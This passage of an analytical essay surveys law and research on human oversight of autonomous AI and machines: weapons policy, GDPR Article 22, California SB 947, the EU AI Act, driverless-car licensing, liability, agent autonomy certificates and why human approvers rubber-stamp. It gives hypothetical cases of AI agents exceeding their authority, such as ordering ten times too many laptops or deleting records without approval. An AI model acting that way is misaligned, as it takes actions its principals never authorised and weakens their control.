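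States that prefer existing law can point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. If an autonomous drone can't distinguish a tank from a bus, using it near buses is already illegal. New definitions could soon be out of date, and states that break the present rules may well break new ones. The ICRC replies that commanders can't reliably follow the existing rules if they can't predict or limit what a weapon will do. It is also hard to punish anyone when the operator trusted the software, the commander trusted the test results and neither chose the victim. Trump's memorandum keeps commanders responsible, but this helps only if someone investigates what happened.

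The choice between these positions depends on what the rule is for. Existing law may be enough to protect civilians if states follow it and limit where they use these weapons. It isn't enough for anyone who wants a person to choose each human target, because the laws of war regulate what an attack does without specifying who or what must make the decision.

### How far competition has pushed

Competition has weakened restraint on autonomous weapons without removing it. States have accepted automatic defence against missiles for decades, and drones that finish an attack by themselves are now common in Ukraine. In both cases, people handed over the parts of the job that they were too slow to do or couldn't do without contact with the weapon. Most governments still want to prohibit or restrict weapons that search for human beings and decide which to kill, and an American official thought it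 worth denying that the United States uses machines to choose its targets.

The direction of US policy is less reassuring. In three years the United States went from supporting a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons to opposing binding rules in Geneva, and it penalised a supplier that wanted a limit in its contract. The remaining US limits are policies, and the department that can waive or rewrite them is also trying to field weapons faster than its rivals. If the Army and the experts in Geneva keep to their schedules, the Army will be fielding autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by about the time the experts finish their draft in 2028.

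## What limits does civil law set on machine decisions?

Unlike states, banks, employers and taxi companies answer to a higher authority, so a legislature can limit what they leave to machines. It can do this in four main ways: forbid decisions made without human involvement, require people to oversee a system, license a system to act alone under stated conditions, or make someone pay for the harm a system causes.

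### Forbidding decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

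An organisation may still leave such a decision entirely to a machine when:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person it concerns;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The machine may therefore decide first, and a human has to look at the case only if the person objects. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

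Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by having software recommend a refusal and an employee sign it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023 with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

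The Court wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. But it did not outlaw credit scores. As the law firm Michalsons explains, it sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provided an exemption.

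"Draws strongly" has no exact threshold. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores probably meets it, while a bank that refuses 60 after checking every applicant's payslips may not. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent whose recommendations employees almost always accept. Article 22 would then apply even if an employee had to approve each decision. Courts would have to extend the ruling, however, because it concerned a score that one company passed to another.

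Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it as part of a package to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi then welcomed signs that member states had dropped the idea. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position. The existing article applies until those negotiations finish.

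California passed a narrower ban in September 2026. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, said in a California Senate press release that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee about the system and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

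California's law lets a manager corroborate a decision to fire someone with the data the AI system used, and it allows other evidence but doesn't require it. Suppose a delivery company's software flags a driver for 12 late deliveries. A manager who opens the delivery log and counts 12 late deliveries may have complied without asking why they were late. Some news reports made the law sound stricter. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, and PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* says a manager must back up the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews.

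The law covers employees but not contractors, and dismissal and discipline but not hiring or promotion. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that an earlier bill covered all of these. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025, citing "overly broad restrictions", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide*. Under the law he signed, a union can waive the protections in a collective agreement that provides its own. Employers may also use systems they reasonably need to meet federal requirements on developing aircraft or on defence and space products.

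Enforcement looks modest. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes $60 of a manager's time, the penalty alone makes compliance cheaper only if the state penalises more than 12% of violations. Courts can add other remedies, though, and once the enforcer shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

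### Requiring oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats autonomy as a normal feature of AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and California's law borrows much of that definition. The Act sets no maximum level of autonomy, but it requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers use to select staff and that lenders use to assess borrowers.

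For credit scoring, the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the software's developer and the bank that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its scores, override them and stop it. The developer must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it, so greater autonomy calls for stronger measures. A large company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

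These rules generally don't require a person to approve each decision. Under the AI Act, a bank could let software refuse thousands of loans a day while trained staff monitor it and reverse the mistakes they find. That puts a human on the loop, but the bank would still need to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR separately. Experiments on oversight can test whether the staff would find many mistakes.

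The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though legislators can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Companies don't have to meet most of these duties yet. The law firm Steptoe notes that the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by adopting changes to the Act on 29 June, about five weeks before that date, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The Commission had argued that companies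 needed technical standards that weren't ready. That is reasonable, but a 16-month delay is long in a field where Anthropic replaced Claude Code's default within half a year.

### Licensing cars to drive themselves

The rules for driverless cars are stricter, and a company needs permission before its car may drive itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see rules that vary with a vehicle's autonomy as a useful precedent for AI agents. They argue that without such distinctions, regulators could apply the same standard to very different agents, which would burden simple agents unnecessarily or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of independent ones.

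In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to deploy must specify the conditions its cars can handle, including the roads, speeds and weather. It must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside those conditions. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

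These conditions can be specific. The first deployment permit for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, allowed its cars to drive themselves in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in nothing worse than light rain or fog. Regulators widened its permissions as it gained experience. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

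Less than two months later, on 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the car pulling over, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

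Because Cruise needed a licence, the DMV had two powers that most regulators of AI agents lack. It could stop a whole fleet in a day without first proving in court that Cruise had broken the law, and it could still let the company test with safety drivers. But it took 22 days to act, partly because it depended on Cruise to tell it what the car had done. Inspectors of AI agents would have the same difficulty if only the developer held the logs.

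Driverless taxis continued to operate in California after the suspension. In November 2025 the DMV approved a far larger area for Waymo, covering much of the Bay Area and Southern California. The state has also been filling a gap in its traffic laws, which were written for cars with a driver to fine. Since July 2026 police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

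Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in assigning responsibility. Before the government authorises a vehicle, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road. The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat while an authorised system is driving generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, but must take over when the system signals.

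A driver who presses the button in such a car therefore hands over responsibility as well as control. A programmer who switches a coding agent from manual to automatic approval does not hand over responsibility in this way. The British government scheduled the full system, including this transfer, for the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme so that companies could run small taxi and bus services without drivers from spring 2026.

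### Paying for harm

Liability law can make a bad choice about a system's autonomy expensive, but it doesn't set how autonomous the system may be. The simplest cases involve a company's software and its own customer. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website. He got the incorrect answer that he could fly first and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

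California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under the law, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame.

Dividing the blame is harder. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's attention. He reached down for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman beside it and injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the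 verdict. The case shows that telling users to pay attention may not protect a company whose product makes it easy for them to stop. The same problem could arise with more parties if an AI agent deletes a customer's records. The developer may have made automatic approval the default, the employer may have allowed it, and the user may have left it on.

An EU directive covering products put on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. Its maker must compensate people for injuries and some kinds of damage that a defect causes, even if the maker wasn't careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the loss when an AI agent books the wrong flights or makes a bad trade. The European Commission proposed another directive to make negligence claims about AI easier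 to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims remain a matter for each country's courts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also list liability for agents among the open problems, and suggest borrowing from the law on people who act for others, which has rules about how much authority an agent has and when the agent can pass work to someone else. Suppose a company tells an AI purchasing agent to buy ten laptops and it orders 100. If the agent were human, the company might have to honour the order because it had made the agent appear authorised. Otherwise, the seller could try to recover the loss from the agent. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so either the company or the seller must bear the loss. Courts haven't established which of them should when neither was careless.

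Britain uses insurance to avoid some of this difficulty with self-driving cars. When an insured, authorised vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a missed update caused the crash. The insurer can limit what it pays to an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install safety-critical updates. A similar scheme for AI agents would protect victims while courts decided who was liable, but someone would have to define which agents need insurance.

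### A certificate for agents

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for AI agents. Something like a driving permit, each certificate would set the highest of the five levels at which an agent may operate. The issuers they suggest include the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and for-profit companies. A company that relied on fees from developers would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

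To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which would present evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. This is modelled on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer of a level 3 agent, for instance, would have to show that the agent consults its user about important choices and doesn't just report them afterwards. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a better agent or a better case. The developer would have to repeat this process to renew a lapsed certificate, though minor changes could get a quicker review.

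Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. Feng and colleagues think this would help people combine agents from different companies. A group made up only of level 1 agents would wait for someone to give them work, while level 5 agents on their own might communicate so little that the group would be hard to steer or audit. A certificate would also help testers decide what to examine, such as long-term planning in a level 5 agent or the timing of a level 3 agent's requests for feedback.

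Testing can't fully establish a maximum. If an agent asks for approval in all of 300 independent test cases that require it, the issuer can be 95% confident that the agent fails to ask in less than about 1% of similar cases. An agent that faced 10,000 such cases a day could still act without approval in up to 100 of them. The issuer could be more confident if separate software blocked the action until a person approved it, because the limit wouldn't depend on the model's behaviour. The certificate would also need to record whether the approver is a person, since Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent.

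The certificates are only a proposal, so they currently have no legal force. A regulator could change that by, for example, requiring hospitals to use only agents certified at level 3 or below.

### When the user can change the setting

Permits and scoring rules work best for machines with one job. A general-purpose agent might both fix software and assess employees, and its user can often turn off the approval requirement with one click.

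A restaurant chain might give such an agent access to its shift records and email, and ask it to deal with employees who are often late. If approval is on, the agent drafts a dismissal letter and a manager clicks to send it. Otherwise, the agent sends the letter itself.

California's SB 947 handles this fairly well because it regulates the decision, whatever the agent's setting. From July 2027, the chain would break the law if it let the agent dismiss someone on its own, or if the manager clicked to approve the dismissal without corroborating the decision. The chain might argue that the agent isn't covered, because the law defines automated systems as ones that issue "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them as typically predictive. That argument would probably fail if the agent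 classified employees before writing to them. But SB 947 and Article 22 of the GDPR each cover only a small part of what agents do. Neither would apply if the agent deleted the chain's accounts or ordered ten times too much fish.

The AI Act is harder to apply, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A developer that sells an agent for ordinary office work and rules out high-risk uses may avoid the high-risk duties. If a European restaurant chain then used the agent to decide whom to dismiss, the chain could become responsible for the developer's duties as well as its own. That gives it a good reason not to use the agent this way, but if it did, it would struggle to meet the design duties because it can't change the software. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties under Article 26.

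An AI agent is hard to license when its users can change its autonomy with a click. Waymo's customers can't tell a car to drive outside its permitted area, but an agent's users can change both where it works and when it stops. A certificate that covered the most permissive setting would describe Claude Code as highly autonomous even when its user approved every action. If it covered only one setting, it would lapse whenever the user chose another. The product could send a signed record of its current setting with each request, so that other agents could check which certificate applied, but anyone running an open-weight model could change the software that produced the record.

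Liability applies at any level of autonomy, provided that a court can find out who chose that level. Feng and colleagues' certificates and the AI Act's record-keeping duties could help courts do so. But liability comes too late for someone who has lost something money can't replace, and it does little for someone who can't afford to sue.

Legislators can also put the limit outside the agent. EU payment rules generally require banks to check an online payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a phone, with exceptions for some small and recurring payments. If the restaurant's agent tries to pay a new supplier €20,000, the bank will normally wait for that check even if the agent's own approval setting is off. The user could get around the check by giving the agent control of the phone and the password, but that is more work than changing a setting, and the user might have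 to bear any loss.

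## Does a human who approves still decide?

When a bank holds a €20,000 payment until someone confirms it, a person is again involved in the decision. But if the restaurant's manager gets 50 such requests a day and confirms them all without opening an invoice, the agent is in effect choosing whom to pay. The agent is then operating with almost no human involvement, even though neither the law nor the agent's settings have changed.

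Human approvers can stop deciding because they trust the system too much, lose concentration, have more to check than they can read, forget how to do the work themselves, or are pressured to hurry. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### How approvers stop deciding

Automation bias is excessive trust in automated advice. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. With a correct suggestion, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. With a wrong one, the least experienced got about 20% right and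 the most experienced about 46%. The radiologists had the evidence they needed on the screen, though they may have been less careful because no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

People also find it hard to keep looking for something they almost never see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone overseeing an agent that rarely goes wrong is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a tool. The earlier calculation of when review pays did not include this effect. If the reviewer's catch rate slipped from 80% to 60% once the agent's error rate reached 0.5%, each review would prevent $1.50 of losses instead of $2.

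A simpler problem is that a reviewer can have too many approvals to get through. With 300 in a six-hour day, a reviewer has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. That is enough time to check that a payment matches an invoice from a known supplier, but far too little to find out whether a driver deserves to lose his job. A reviewer could also read a short command in that time, but probably not the script that the command runs. A common guideline for code, from a study of reviews at Cisco, is to read no more than about 500 lines an hour, which is ten lines in 72 seconds.

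Spending more than the average time on some cases also leaves less for the others. If ten of the 300 cases need 20 minutes each, the other 290 get about 33 seconds each. Unless she can leave some cases for the next day, a conscientious reviewer who investigates whatever looks suspicious has to approve more of the rest with little scrutiny.

Approvers may also lose the skills they need for checking. A 2025 study looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

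Pilots have had this problem for longer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

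An alert and skilled approver may still have reasons to avoid delays. Elish notes that before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Someone who approves an AI agent's work may feel a milder version of this pressure, because refusing would delay a colleague.

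### A company that doubled its output

Software companies' records show how review changes as AI produces more of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the program.

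By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The changes had also become longer.

| Measure | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
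| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Some of this was an open change of policy, since late in the period the company began letting AI review approve some pull requests. But among the pull requests that a person still reviewed, the share with a written comment also fell, from about 44% to 31%. A silent approval isn't always careless, because a good change may need no comment. Still, the median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had limited attention. A rule that a person must approve every change would not distinguish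 a careful reading from a quick click.

He and colleagues found little damage to code quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, the developer behind it was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week than after other changes, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that developers were doing more work in general rather than repairing bad code.

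These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate partly measures how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high when they become lenient. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026), which examined 40,214 pull requests, also found that characteristics of the submitter dominated whether a change got merged. Reverts are a better measure, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were reading less of the code. Reverts also miss security holes that nobody has found yet and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. As He and colleagues accept, they "cannot rule out quality costs". But automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or the earlier human reviews may never have prevented many faults.

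One company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is an unusual case, but other studies find a similar, though less consistent, decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI pull requests. Among what the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that a person made with AI closed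 without explicit review.

Reviewers seem at least as interested in AI's work as in people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined attracted more comments than human ones, although they merged faster. After the company set its goal, He and colleagues found, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. People may examine AI-written changes quite closely when they review them, but there are now so many changes that they review a smaller share.

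### Rules that assume people can check

Many laws assume that a person will catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared that assumption with the research on how people use automated advice. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

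Bans on solely automated decisions still allow the token signatures discussed earlier, and giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem either. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. The policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it precisely. Several recommend explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the overseer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

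Green also sees a contradiction when an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to correct it. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it. He would make agencies publish a justification for each algorithm, including evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

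This is a strong argument against using human approval to excuse a bad system, but a weaker one against the idea that people can improve a good system, because they may have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Researchers later found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they had other information about the families. Green mentions this case as an exception.

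His evidence also comes mainly from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and predates today's AI agents. Such predictions are harder to check on the spot than an agent's code. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his findings aren't evidence against audits or limits that people set in advance.

### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology, and often the people who designed it or chose to use it.

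American news reports on the Air France crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to the airspeed sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up on this model. Replacement had begun, but this aircraft still had the old sensors. The stall warning also misled the crew. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings, and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

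In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was in control. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car that usually needed no help, and people do that kind of task badly.

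Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. So people seem more likely to blame an operator who looks as though she could have intervened, and an approval button makes any operator look that way. If an agent deletes a client's records on a day when an employee approved 300 actions, the log will record that she approved the deletion, but probably not that she had 72 seconds to think about it or who decided that 300 was a reasonable number.

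### Control without a person at every step

If approving an action is different from controlling it, perhaps people can control a system without approving everything it does. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the relevant facts. A system that tracks them would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different in a way that mattered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

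Tracing means being able to link what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Similarly, responsibility for an agent's mistake may lie with the executive who deployed the agent or the engineer who tested it.

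The delivery driver with 12 late deliveries shows why approval may satisfy neither condition. Suppose the depot loaded his van late each time. If the software would recommend firing him no matter who caused the delays, it doesn't track a reason that matters, and a manager who only counts the late deliveries doesn't correct this. Tracing also fails if the manager doesn't know what the software leaves out and nobody at the supplier accepts responsibility for how employers use it. A system that checked the loading times and sent disputed cases to someone who understood its limits could be under better control, even if it handled most complaints alone.

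Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet these conditions for meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should follow. The conditions are also hard to test for a general-purpose AI agent, because its developers can try only a few of the situations it will face and can't fully explain why the underlying model acts as it does.

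### Making approval count

One reply is that people approve badly when their job is badly designed, and organisations can redesign it. They could reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo. If only 15 of the 300 daily approvals qualify, the reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each. The agent would gain autonomy over the other 285, so software would have to keep those actions within fixed limits, and someone should check a sample afterwards. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and monitor which code people no longer read.

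A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening supports this approach. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial included more than 100,000 women, and for half of them, AI software estimated the risk of cancer and sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in this group and found 29% more cancers than in the other half. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using radiologists' time better. The method also depends on software that ranks cases well, and an AI agent may fail to identify which of its own actions are risky.

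Reviewers also need time to think for themselves and the authority to refuse. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm's advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A manager might write down what she expects a repair to cost before opening the agent's proposed payment. In one experiment he cites, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction could end up removing those designs.

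Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before they override an algorithm. Green thinks researchers should test whether this helps. The requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the algorithm less work than disagreeing. For the riskiest actions, an organisation could require a written reason for approving as well.

Finally, organisations can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. This also makes targets less rare. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare ones. Anthropic's test of permission prompts worked similarly.

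An employer could also test its own reviewers with planted errors, provided that software blocks any planted action they approve. If one request in 100 were planted, a reviewer who handles 300 a day would see 200 planted errors in about 67 working days. If she caught 120 of them, the employer could estimate her catch rate at 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because someone who spots a command to erase a hard drive may still miss a wrong account number. Regulators could ask for the results too. An employer whose reviewers caught only about 14% of planted errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would find it hard to argue that its reviewers were making the decisions.

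## Is it enough to govern deployment while capability rises?

Planted errors, driving permits, compulsory insurance and approval rules apply to systems that people are already using, and they don't stop a developer from training a more capable system. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

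If limits at release are enough, society can decide how much autonomy AI systems get without limiting their capability. This approach would fail if a system could do serious harm before its release, or if a developer released a system that nobody could withdraw. Researchers, campaigners and company heads have proposed setting limits at several other points. They disagree most about how dangerous a capable system is before anyone has given it much to do.

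### Governing what people do with AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for governing use in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They would concentrate on keeping power from capable AI systems. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can do this once a system is sufficiently capable, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the system act as people intend.

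They prefer methods from older branches of engineering to having a person approve every action, which they expect would lead to rubber-stamping or to losing to a less careful competitor. Auditors can check a system before and during use, monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong, and a circuit breaker can stop the system when it passes a set threshold. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task needs, so an agent that reconciles invoices could read the accounts but couldn't pay anyone.

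Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of the work of governing deployment themselves, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They compare four developers of self-driving cars and find that Waymo, the most cautious, has also done best. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies have faced few consequences for the harm that critics blame on their recommendation algorithms, because it is hard to trace a harm to an algorithm. Harm from an AI agent is easy to trace when the agent deletes a customer's database, as it is when a self-driving car crashes, but harder to trace when the agent gives slightly bad advice to millions of people for years.

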